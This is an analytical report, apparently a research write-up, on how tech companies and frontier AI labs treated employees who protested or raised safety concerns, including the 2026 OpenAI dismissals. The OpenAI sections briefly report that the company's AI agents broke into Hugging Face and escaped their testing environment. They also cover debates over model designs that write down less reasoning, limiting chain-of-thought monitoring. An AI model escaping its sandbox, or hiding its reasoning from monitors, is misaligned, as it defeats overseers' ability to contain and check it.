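Google said that it often reassigns employees as its business changes and that there had been "no retaliation here". About 10,000 employees watched an employee-run meeting about the allegations, according to Fortune (2019). Stapleton left in June and Whittaker in July. By then, four of the walkout's seven organizers had resigned, according to Wired. That is a lot for eight months, but people who organize a walkout may already be unhappy with their employer. No court or agency ruled on either woman's claims.

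Stapleton's account closely resembles the usual pattern of marginalization. Google's reversal of the demotion doesn't show who was right. The original decision may have been hard to defend, or the company may have let her keep her team to avoid the cost of a lawsuit.

### Google's 2019 dismissals

In 2019, some Google employees asked the company not to work for US Customs and Border Protection. Several thousand employees reportedly protested against management that year, though far fewer organized the protests. Google didn't publicly agree to refuse the agency's work. Starting in November, it fired five employees who had led protests against company policies and tried to organize their colleagues, possibly into a union.

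Google said the five employees had broken its data-security policies. One of them, Laurence Berland, had openly criticized the border work. Another, Kathryn Spiers, had written a browser notification that reminded colleagues of their right to organize. Google said she had misused her access to a security tool.

In December 2020, the NLRB issued a complaint, a formal accusation by the agency's lawyers and not a ruling, over the dismissals of Berland and Spiers. It left out several of the workers' other allegations. TRT World's *US to accuse Google for unlawfully monitoring workers* reports Berland's statement that the agency had found Google acted illegally when it dismissed one worker for opening documents about how the company polices its internal forums. He also said the agency considered some of Google's limits on access to documents illegal in themselves. Google settled with Berland in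 2021 (Peters, *Google settles with worker allegedly fired for his workplace activism*), so no judge decided whether it had dismissed him lawfully.

If Berland's summary is accurate, the case was about more than pretext. Even when an employer really does dismiss an employee for breaking a rule, the dismissal may be illegal if the rule itself unlawfully restricts organizing.

### Amazon's dismissal of Emily Cunningham and Maren Costa

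Cunningham and Costa were designers at Amazon's Seattle headquarters and leaders of Amazon Employees for Climate Justice. The group wanted Amazon to cut its carbon emissions much faster and stop selling specialized services to oil companies. More than 8,700 employees signed its open letter in 2019. The day before a walkout that September, Amazon promised to reach net zero carbon emissions by 2040. This was a substantial concession, although the group had asked for zero by 2030.

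When the pandemic began, the two women turned to conditions in Amazon's warehouses. They circulated a petition, offered to match donations to warehouse workers and invited office staff to an online meeting with those workers. Amazon dismissed both women in April 2020, saying they had repeatedly violated internal policies and that the right to criticize working conditions did not exempt employees from those policies. The women said Amazon was punishing them for organizing.

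Amazon's treatment of other employees makes its explanation look weaker. In January 2020, after Amazon had warned Costa and others about speaking publicly, more than 300 employees deliberately broke the same communications policy by publishing critical comments under their own names. Amazon did not fire them en masse. It could answer that Costa and Cunningham had broken the policy repeatedly, along with other rules, so the comparison isn't decisive.

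In April 2021, NLRB officials concluded that the dismissals were illegal. Amazon settled that September, just before a hearing. It agreed to pay the women their lost wages and post a notice that it can't fire employees for organizing, but the women didn't return to their jobs.

### Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell

Gebru and Mitchell jointly led Google's ethical AI team. Their dispute with the company began over research and became a collective protest only after Gebru left. Gebru had written a paper on the risks of large language models with colleagues and outside academics. In late 2020, Google told her to withdraw it or remove the names of Google employees. She asked who had objected and why, and said that if Google wouldn't meet her conditions, she would arrange a date to leave.

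Google replied that it accepted Gebru's resignation, effective immediately. It cited a message in which she had criticized the company's diversity efforts and told a group of colleagues to stop working on them. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said that the paper ignored relevant recent work and was submitted with too little time for review. Gebru says she never resigned and that Google fired her.

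About 2,700 Google employees then signed a letter asking the company to explain how it had handled the paper and to commit to research integrity. Pichai apologized for the distrust Gebru's departure had caused and promised a review. In February 2021, Google announced that it would change how it reviews papers and handles sensitive departures, and it dismissed Mitchell the same day.

Mitchell had publicly defended Gebru and reportedly used a program to search her own work messages for evidence of how Google had treated her colleague. Google said she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Mitchell said she had tried to raise concerns about discrimination and Gebru's departure. No court or labor agency has publicly ruled on either case.

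This case is probably the most relevant one here to AI safety staff, because Google employed both women to find problems with AI. If Google wanted to keep the dispute quiet, it failed. The letter from 2,700 colleagues came after Gebru left and protested how Google had treated her.

### Google's dismissals after the Project Nimbus sit-ins

On April 16, 2024, Google employees held sit-ins in Sunnyvale, California, and New York to demand that the company drop Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government. They also complained of discrimination against Palestinian, Arab and Muslim staff.

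Legal Newsline summarizes a judge's account of the Sunnyvale protest, based on the dismissed workers' allegations. More than a dozen employees went to a floor with executive offices and taped a banner inside the unoccupied office of Google Cloud's head, Thomas Kurian. When security told them to move to another floor, about ten left immediately and five stayed until police removed them that evening. In New York, police arrested four people.

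Google kept the contract and dismissed 28 people the next day. Its head of security said in a memo that an investigation had found all of them were involved, according to TRT World's *Google fires dozens of employees for protesting its ties with Israel*. The protest group, No Tech for Apartheid, said some of them hadn't directly taken part. Nine people had been arrested, so at least 19 of the 28 had not. A later complaint to the NLRB put the number of people who had lost their jobs or been put on forced leave at about 50, according to Claims Journal.

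Google said employees had physically disrupted its offices and blocked colleagues from using them. This explanation seems plausible for people who refused for hours to leave an executive's office. It is less plausible for anyone who left when asked, though they might still have broken a rule by entering.

Two lawsuits against Google are continuing. In September 2025, Judge Beth Labson Freeman let a group of former employees pursue a retaliation claim under Title VII, the federal law that bans workplace discrimination and protects employees who oppose it. According to HR Dive, she said the court needed more facts to decide whether their conduct was reasonable. In 2026, a New York judge, Jesse Furman, let a software engineer, Joelle Skaf, pursue a similar claim. JNS's *Judge allows retaliation claims in ex-Google employee's lawsuit over Israel protest* reports that he thought Google's arguments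 about politics and disruption might eventually win. Neither judge decided whether Google had retaliated.

Furman dismissed Skaf's separate whistleblower claim because Skaf hadn't plausibly alleged that she reasonably believed Google was breaking anti-genocide laws, or that she had told the company its conduct was illegal. A protester who calls a contract immoral without explaining why it might be illegal could easily have the same problem.

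In May 2026, an AI engineer in the UK filed a legal claim alleging that Google had dismissed them over protests against the company's work with the Israeli government (Booth, 2026).

### Microsoft and the Israeli military

The campaign No Azure for Apartheid began in May 2024 with a petition asking Microsoft to stop providing Azure, its cloud service, to the Israeli government and to protect pro-Palestinian speech at work. A protest at the Redmond headquarters later that year drew a large crowd, but the actions that followed were much smaller. When protesters occupied the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, in August 2025, police arrested seven people, only two of whom still worked for the company.

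Microsoft made its main concession a month after that sit-in, when it said on September 25 that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry. It had hired a law firm to investigate after the Guardian and two other outlets reported in August that an Israeli surveillance agency was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. The journalists' findings may have mattered more than the protests, and Microsoft kept its other Israeli contracts. A year after the sit-in, organizers were still asking it to cut ties (KIRO 7, *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties*, 2026).

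In the meantime, Microsoft had dismissed at least eight employees. Two had organized the 2024 protest, and two lost their jobs after protests during the company's 50th anniversary celebration in April 2025, where one of them interrupted a speech. It dismissed four more that August, including the two employees arrested in Smith's office. Microsoft attributed the August dismissals to serious policy breaches and to safety concerns created by the demonstrations, according to TRT World's *Microsoft fires two more employees over pro-Palestine protests*.

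In July 2026, NLRB lawyers concluded that the two dismissals over the 2024 protest were lawful (NLRB, *Microsoft Corporation, 19-CA-364190 (Advice closing email)*, 2026). The petition had contained one demand about employees' safety, but the invitation to the protest only linked to a toolkit that linked to the petition. The lawyers thought this connection was too weak to make working conditions one of the protest's aims, so the law on concerted activity didn't cover the protest.

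The workers also argued that doing business with Israel could damage Microsoft's reputation, and therefore its profits and their pay. The lawyers rejected this too, reasoning that attempts to influence a company's product or general direction aren't protected just because they might affect its finances. A safety researcher who argues that a dangerous model could bankrupt her lab, and so end her salary, would probably get the same answer.

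The lawyers also saw too little evidence of pretext. Microsoft had taken no action over the petition, and had earlier disciplined one of the workers only for two offensive comments. Security had repeatedly told the organizers to move the protest to public land nearby. The advice isn't binding, but it indicates how the agency's general counsel is likely to treat similar cases (Decker, 2026). It doesn't cover the 2025 dismissals. The agency's docket lists another retaliation charge against Microsoft, filed in May 2025, as open.

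### Union organizing at Google DeepMind

Staff at Google DeepMind, a London-based AI lab, want Google to stop the Israeli and US militaries from using its technology. In a union bid launched in May 2026, they also asked for an independent ethics body and the right to refuse work on moral grounds, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. They want Google to restore its 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons. Google made that promise after thousands of employees opposed its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program, but removed it from its website in February 2025, nearly seven years later.

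More than 600 Google employees signed a letter against a new deal with the Pentagon. Among DeepMind staff in the Communication Workers Union, 98% of those who voted backed its bid for recognition. That result is weak evidence of the views of the roughly 1,000 staff the union hopes to represent. One employee complained in The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026) that management had ignored two earlier petitions signed by hundreds.

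Google has conceded nothing on the military contracts. It says it has listened to supporters and opponents of a union and acted in good faith. On November 12, 2026, two unions asked a British government body to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026).

By December 1, staff expected to vote soon on a union. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that the company thinks a union could negotiate only over matters like hours and holiday pay. That argument has some basis, since Britain's compulsory recognition procedure covers pay, hours and holidays. The organizers could therefore win the vote and still have no right to negotiate over military work.

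There are no reports that DeepMind dismissed any organizer of the union bid. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reported in October that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who supported the union, had resigned over military contracts. She published her employment agreement, which barred staff from ever disparaging the company. Steinhorn writes that DeepMind is now looking to amend the lifelong ban in existing contracts. Employees told her that management had seemed "timid" and worried about losing people. Her publication sympathizes with unions, and the employees have an interest in looking strong before a vote.

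The organizers may also be safer because they are harder to identify. Steinhorn's interviewees spoke anonymously and said they were inspired by a Serbian student movement that avoided having a leader. A union official can write to management on their behalf, so no employee has to be the first to sign.

### Comparing the cases

The table counts Whittaker's complaint under the walkout, although her dispute with Google may have had more to do with the ethics council.

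| Case | Known participants | Main concession | Organizers or leading critics | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google walkout, 2018 | 20,000 | End of forced arbitration | Four of seven resigned; two alleged retaliation | Routine reassignment |
| Google, 2019 | Several thousand | None on border work | Five dismissals | Data security |
| Amazon, 2019–20 | 8,700 signatories on climate | Climate pledge | Two dismissals | Repeated policy violations |
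| Google ethical AI, 2020–21 | 2,700 signatories | New review procedures | Two disputed or forced departures | Resignation; data security |
| Google Nimbus, 2024 | Dozens | None | 28 immediate dismissals, including other participants | Disruption |
| Microsoft, 2024–25 | Petition; later small protests | Restriction of some services | At least eight dismissals, not all of organizers | Disruption; policy violations |
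| DeepMind, 2026 | More than 600 signatories across Google | None on military work | No reported dismissals | Not applicable |

People who only signed a letter or joined a walkout mostly seem to have kept their jobs, as we would expect if companies want to deter protest without losing thousands of staff. But nobody has checked the appraisals of the 20,000 people who joined Google's walkout. A few hundred managers could each have marked down a participant without any journalist hearing about it.

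Organizers are also more likely than other participants to have broken a rule. At Microsoft in 2024, security gave its instructions to the people setting up the event, which made them the obvious ones to accuse of ignoring those instructions. A company that enforces its rules fairly could therefore still dismiss mainly organizers. The 300 people at Amazon matter because they show how a company treats ordinary employees who break the same rule.

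The companies' explanations for dismissals changed as the protests did. Google cited data security in 2019 and again when it dismissed Mitchell in 2021, while companies mainly cited disruption after the sit-ins of 2024 and 2025. No company justified any of the dismissals above mainly by publicly accusing someone of leaking documents to a journalist, although Google accused Mitchell of moving files outside the company. Employees who gather evidence inside a company seem to face different legal risks from those who occupy an office, but both can give the employer a reason for dismissal unrelated to their demands.

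Concessions didn't reliably protect the employees who pushed for them. Amazon announced its climate pledge seven months before it dismissed Cunningham and Costa, and Google announced new research procedures on the day it dismissed Mitchell. Granting part of a demand may make it less risky to punish the people behind it, because colleagues who got some of what they wanted are less likely to resign in protest. Or different people may have made the two decisions, with an executive changing a policy because the critics had a point and security staff separately enforcing a rule.

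### Legal protection has weakened

The NLRB has recently abandoned two other cases it had pursued. In 2022, SpaceX employees criticized Elon Musk's public behavior in an open letter and asked the company to enforce its harassment rules consistently. More than 400 reportedly signed it. SpaceX dismissed several of those involved, and its president said the letter had distracted staff and made some feel pressured to sign.

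The NLRB accused SpaceX of illegal retaliation in 2024 but dropped the case in February 2026 without deciding whether the firings were retaliatory. The agency said it had no jurisdiction over the company, according to Fox Business' *NLRB dismisses SpaceX case over fired engineers, signals no future enforcement action*. SpaceX's staff are covered by a different labor law that lacks equivalent protection for collective action, Claims Journal (2026) reported.

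In 2021, Apple fired Janneke Parrish, who had encouraged colleagues to share accounts of harassment and discrimination. NLRB lawyers alleged in January 2025 that the firing was illegal, but withdrew the allegation later that year (Insurance Journal, 2025). Apple has denied wrongdoing. An organizer who relied on the agency's earlier view of the law would have learned only years after being fired that the view had changed.

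### Publicized cases and a changing labor market

All of these cases became public, usually because someone lost a job or thousands of people protested. Nobody has counted the petition organizers whom managers left alone, so the cases can't show what proportion of organizers suffer retaliation. The figure of four resignations among seven organizers is also hard to interpret, because there is no comparable group of employees who shared the organizers' complaints but didn't organize.

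Protest tactics changed between 2018 and 2025, so harsher punishments don't by themselves show that companies became harsher. Occupying an executive's office until the police arrive is more disruptive than walking out for an afternoon, and Google might well have dismissed people for a ten-hour sit-in in 2018 too.

Employers had also become less worried about losing staff. Google announced 12,000 job cuts in January 2023, and Microsoft cut more than 15,000 jobs in 2025. A company that is already laying people off has less reason to fear that a few dismissals will lead to resignations. Layoffs can also conceal retaliation, or falsely suggest it, because some of the people who lose their jobs will happen to be activists. The Communications Workers of America accused Microsoft of including more than 400 unionized video game staff in mass layoffs without negotiating, according to Law360's *CWA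 Says Microsoft Gutted Game Unions Without Negotiating*. The accusation doesn't establish that Microsoft chose them because they were unionized.

If bargaining power explains the difference, we would expect companies to treat scarce AI researchers more gently than other staff. The quiet response to DeepMind's organizers fits that prediction. But those organizers have also avoided sit-ins, concealed their names and worked through a union under British law, so their scarcity may explain little of the response.

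## What has happened to individual dissenters at frontier AI labs?

Since 2024, OpenAI has dismissed at least five employees who had raised concerns about safety or security. It denies that the concerns were the reason, and no court has publicly ruled on any of the five dismissals. Managers have overridden other employees' warnings but, as far as anyone knows, have not punished those employees. Several researchers have resigned in protest.

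### Leopold Aschenbrenner's security memo

Aschenbrenner was on OpenAI's Superalignment team. He wrote a memo warning that the company's security was too weak to keep its secrets from foreign spies, and he shared it with the board after a major security incident. According to his account, quoted in *OpenAI #8* on the blog thezvi, HR gave him an official warning for going to the board and told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive.

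OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He says he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He also says that before dismissing him, OpenAI interviewed him about his views on safety, his team's loyalty to the company and what he did when the board briefly removed Sam Altman in November 2023. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the New York Times in July 2024 that his concerns had not led to his departure.

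Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him the memo was why it was firing him instead of giving him a warning. If so, the dismissal could be retaliation even if the leak was real, because someone who had shared the same document but written no memo would have kept their job. But his recollection is the only public evidence of that conversation.

The memo was a complaint to the board that executives had left the company exposed, and managers tend to react badly to criticism that embarrasses them in front of others. The theory that organizations retaliate to protect practices they depend on doesn't explain this case very well, because the memo contained no request for OpenAI to delay a product.

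### Exit agreements that tied equity to silence

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI also required departing employees to give up their vested equity, meaning the shares they had already earned, unless they signed an agreement not to criticize the company. At least one former employee said they had refused to sign and given up equity worth far more than the rest of their family's wealth.

Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the clause. According to Al-Wafd's *OpenAI تلغي اتفاقية مثيرة للجدل مع الموظفين*, OpenAI then told former employees that it had never canceled vested equity and never would, whether or not they had signed. It released them from their promise not to disparage the company, unless the promise was mutual, and said it would remove the wording from its exit papers.

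This left open whether OpenAI could still exclude people from the share sales it arranges. When critics asked, the company repeated that it didn't cancel equity.

The agreements applied to everyone who left, including people with no complaint, so they weren't retaliation against anyone in particular. They set a penalty in advance for criticizing the company. In Emerson's terms, they kept former employees dependent on the company after it had stopped paying them.

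### Disputes at xAI and over ChatGPT's "adult mode"

Devin Kim sued xAI in June 2026, alleging that it had dismissed him in September 2025 for pressing for safety measures. The lawsuit presents Kim's side, so it can't show whether xAI had another reason. By Kim's account, the dispute was about what the company should do, whereas most disputes at OpenAI have been about what employees told outsiders.

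A senior safety executive at OpenAI warned that a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT would harm users and that the company's safeguards against child exploitation weren't effective enough. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had fired her, according to *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026), a press release from the advocacy group Demand Progress. OpenAI said it fired her because she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denied. The company said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

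In experiments, formal authority reduced hostility towards people who made moral objections, though the effect was smaller for women. Her rank evidently didn't save her job, but we can't tell from one disputed case whether it helped her in other ways.

### What Balesni, Korbak and Wang were working on

Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang lost their jobs at OpenAI on October 1, 2026. In a 2025 paper they led before joining the company, Balesni and Korbak argued that developers should preserve their ability to monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. Wang, a coauthor, became a program manager on OpenAI's safety team.

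The fullest account of the dismissals is a Wall Street Journal article, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In the summer of 2026, employees at several AI companies were discussing new model designs that could reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal chat channel whose two dozen members included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

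By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says he gave Greenblatt a copy without company secrets, after OpenAI authorized him to discuss it with Greenblatt.

Korbak disagreed with OpenAI about how much access outside investigators should get. The company had agreed to let METR investigate how, in July, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property, while Korbak argued internally that METR would get too little access. OpenAI allowed a limited inquiry and made Korbak METR's technical contact. METR brought in Greenblatt to help, and Korbak wrote to him on OpenAI's chat system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

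Wang, whose main concern was speed, was one of more than a thousand lab employees who signed a public letter calling for slower development. All three had also posted on X in September about safety risks or the need to slow down, according to Reporter.gr's *H OpenAI αρνείται ότι απέλυσε ερευνητές που προειδοποιούσαν για τους κινδύνους*.

### The leak inquiry

On September 1, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks, OpenAI began looking for the source.

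OpenAI's security team called in the three researchers, among others. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see Balesni's Signal messages with him. They asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of the researchers had set their chats with Greenblatt to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them.

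Each of them described a somewhat different reason:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him it was because of how he had communicated with METR.
- Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organizations. He took this as an accusation of leaking.
- Wang says OpenAI accused her of repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, that she asked IT to remove it nearly a year earlier, and that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately.

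All three deny ever sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak.

On October 8, the three published their letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees, in which they wrote that they had acted "within the working norms of the time". According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they asked the company to keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors, preserve its ability to monitor its models, protect open discussion between its safety researchers and outsiders, and set clear rules on working with outside safety groups. On X, Balesni called the firing "pretextual".

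OpenAI replied the next day that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information. In its statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company referred to a breach "beyond what's outlined in the letter" and said it doesn't dismiss anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the firings. She said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the email account itself. OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a "pattern of misconduct" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

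### How strong is each side's case?

OpenAI had tolerated a lot of open criticism. According to thezvi, Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what the company did but happy that he was allowed to say so. Three days before the dismissals, OpenAI shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of security concerns its own researchers had raised. A company determined to silence its safety staff would be unlikely to act on a warning at such expense, although different executives may have decided on the dismissals.

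OpenAI may well have had a strict rule about sharing model designs and a real reason to enforce it. When Anthropic gave METR "employee-like access" in October, it told its own staff not to share model architectures because of the risk of leaks.

However, OpenAI has never said publicly what information the three researchers mishandled, and they say they got no written explanation. Its account is also hard to reconcile with what Korbak says he heard. OpenAI didn't link the firings to METR when it spoke to Fortune. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that OpenAI told NPR the mishandling went beyond the three researchers' work with an outside group, which suggests that this work was part of it. These statements could all be true if there were several violations, but nobody outside the company can check.

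An employer's silence about why it fired someone isn't good evidence of a pretext, because employers have legal and ethical reasons not to publish accusations against former staff. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him exactly why it fired him. thezvi suggests that the company looked worse when he repeated this, so it may also have learned to give fewer details.

OpenAI may also have sincerely but wrongly believed that the three were leaking. Balesni later said part of him hoped it was "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", as quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. That wouldn't be retaliation in the usual sense, but colleagues might draw the same lesson from it as they would from retaliation. Korbak says some of them are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns.

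### What has happened since

The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR. Instead, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other outside assessors on November 16. However, one of them, Apollo Research, can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently (thezvi quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. An employee who tells Apollo about a problem may therefore not be able to make it public that way without OpenAI's confirmation or other evidence.

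On October 29, twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman about the dismissals. They called the three "apparent whistleblowers" and asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was a fireable offense. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, and wanted a promise not to fire people for sharing safety information. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) gives November 13 as the deadline for answers. By early December, there were no reports of a reply, or of a lawsuit by any of the three.

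The letter's lead author, Rep. Greg Casar, had already asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their security incidents in August. Both answered, but he complained that neither had been transparent enough (*Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses*, 2026). OpenAI could ignore his party while it was in the minority, but that will be harder from January 3, 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers and can subpoena documents (Hendrix and Jackson, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, 2026).

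### Warnings that managers overrode

Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees say OpenAI added no security measures. The New York Times saw the messages, and its article appears in DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. An OpenAI spokesman said the company takes such reports seriously and has internal channels for them.

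The article mentions no reprisal against either employee. This fits the dependence theory, even though the employees were asking for something that could slow a release, the kind of request a lab has most reason to refuse. The executives could refuse it without harm to themselves at the time, and they had no need to punish anyone while the warning stayed inside the company.

Managers may usually ignore safety warnings like this, but the public rarely hears about it. These emails made the news only because agents later attacked another company. They also show that an employee can avoid punishment and still change nothing, which seemed to worry federal employees more than retaliation did.

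On November 16, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The introduction to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI's internal culture put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, and that the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped their testing environment. It also quotes current and former employees on the risk of losing control of AI. It does not allege that OpenAI punished employees who pointed out danger.

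OpenAI says it has worked hard to investigate the incidents and that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found, according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). If the case goes ahead, the state could demand internal emails, which might show whether other warnings got the same response.

### Resignations in protest

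Some dissenters left before anyone could dismiss them. After Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and complained about his team's computing power, the company said it had promised the computing power to safety research in general, not just to his team. It also disbanded the team. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes this as a pattern across technology companies, in which executives lose interest in a safety team, its members speak out, and the company dissolves it in a reorganization. It's hard to call such a reorganization punishment for speaking out, because it also affects colleagues who never complained, and the team may already have been losing support.

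Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, left OpenAI in October 2024. According to Fortune (2024), he wrote that the company had increasingly restricted what he could publish. He didn't present the restrictions as retaliation. Most of his criticism was about AI companies in general, and he listed Altman among the people who had commented on a draft. He also thought warnings about AI would be more credible from outside the industry, because people couldn't dismiss them as hype.

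Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 had much more effect. Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. He left days after METR published its report on the Hugging Face attack, which had alarmed him. Soon afterwards, Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, endorsed the idea of slowing down frontier development, though the attack had already put both under pressure. David Robinson resigned from OpenAI around the beginning of October and criticized its attitude to risk, according to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*.

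A resignation isn't evidence of retaliation unless the employer drove the person out, and neither Brundage nor Coxon is known to have claimed that. But people who might have faced retaliation may resign first, so a lab whose strongest critics keep leaving could have few disputed dismissals without being any more tolerant than OpenAI.

### Do these cases fit the research?

The OpenAI cases differ in what the employees wanted and whom they talked to.

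| Employee | Main concern | Contact with outsiders | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Weak security | Sent a document to three researchers | Dismissal |
| Safety executive | "Adult mode" | None reported | Dismissal |
| Two employees | Poor monitoring of tests | None reported at the time | Warnings overridden |
| Balesni | Models with hidden reasoning | Greenblatt, with permission by his account | Dismissal |
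| Korbak | METR's limited access | METR and Greenblatt | Dismissal |
| Wang | Speed of development | Signed a public letter | Dismissal |

Outside contact may make dismissal more likely. OpenAI dismissed all four of the people who dealt with outsiders or criticized the industry publicly, and one of the three with no reported outside contact. But seven cases that reached the news can't establish a pattern, and employees are also most likely to break a confidentiality rule when they talk to outsiders. Wang's signature probably explains little by itself, since more than a thousand people signed the same letter.

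Balesni and Korbak lost their jobs despite their expertise. They had led a prominent paper on monitoring AI models, and Korbak was METR's contact at OpenAI. OpenAI may have valued their work but not needed it in order to release a model.

Dismissal is much more prominent in these cases than in surveys of whistleblowers, probably because milder treatment, such as being left out of a meeting, doesn't make the news. There are still hints of it. Aschenbrenner describes an HR warning, and Wang wrote, according to KJZZ, that people inside OpenAI were hearing vague rumors meant to discredit the three.

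### What would separate a breach from a pretext?

It would be most useful to compare the three with colleagues who did the same things but hadn't criticized OpenAI. Its investigators called in others as well. If some of them had also used disappearing Signal messages with outside researchers and kept their jobs, OpenAI would have to explain the difference. Korbak says such messages are a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley, so there may be plenty of people to compare. OpenAI's account would look much stronger if it had also dismissed non-critics for the same conduct.

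Other claims would be easier to check. If OpenAI authorized Balesni to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt, there is probably a message or a witness to confirm it. The remaining question would be whether he sent more than the company allowed. IT records could show whether and when Wang asked for her access to the executive's email to be removed.

The timing is weak evidence either way, because the three posted their warnings in the same month as the leak inquiry. It would help to know why the investigators picked them. They may have followed a clue, such as who had seen the design described in The Information, or started with people managers already found troublesome.

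OpenAI holds most of these records, so outsiders would need its cooperation or a subpoena to see them. Any Signal messages that disappeared may be unrecoverable, which would make it hard for either OpenAI or the researchers to prove whether those messages contained secrets.

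## How have AI labs received collective letters from their staff?

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed a 2026 letter in which their employees asked the US government to act. OpenAI gave a more guarded answer to a 2024 letter that asked the labs themselves to protect critics. There are no reports that a lab punished anyone simply for signing either letter, although OpenAI dismissed a signer of the 2026 letter, Jasmine Wang, two months later.

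### "A Right to Warn"

On June 4, 2024, 13 current and former lab employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind, according to Time. They wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be ignoring the problem. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

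1. Not to ban criticism of the company over risks, or punish it by interfering with vested equity or other benefits.
2. To create a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organization.
3. To let staff raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

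The fourth request is the hardest for a company to accept, because the company would have to tolerate losing some secrets. As a compromise, the signers proposed that once an adequate anonymous process existed, employees should use it first. A lab could therefore make public disclosures less likely by granting the second request, which was for such a process.

All four signers who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, but only two of the eight former lab employees did. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any lab to sign by name. He may have had less to fear, since the controversy at the time was mostly about OpenAI.

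OpenAI said that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employees Want Protections to Speak Out on ‘Serious Risks’ of AI* (2024). It also pointed to its question-and-answer sessions with the board, office hours with leaders and anonymous "integrity hotline". These covered only part of the signers' second request, which also included a route to regulators and outside experts. Google and Anthropic didn't immediately respond to questions from the press (Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter*).

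OpenAI had already met part of the first request by releasing former employees from their promise not to disparage it. Jacob Hilton, one of the signers, gave the company credit for this but said employees might still fear being fired and sued for damages. Google DeepMind's employment agreement still included a lifelong ban on disparagement in October 2026.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

The second letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), came out on July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. In it, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" that progress. The letter had 1,386 signers by the time Wang posted about it on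 X.

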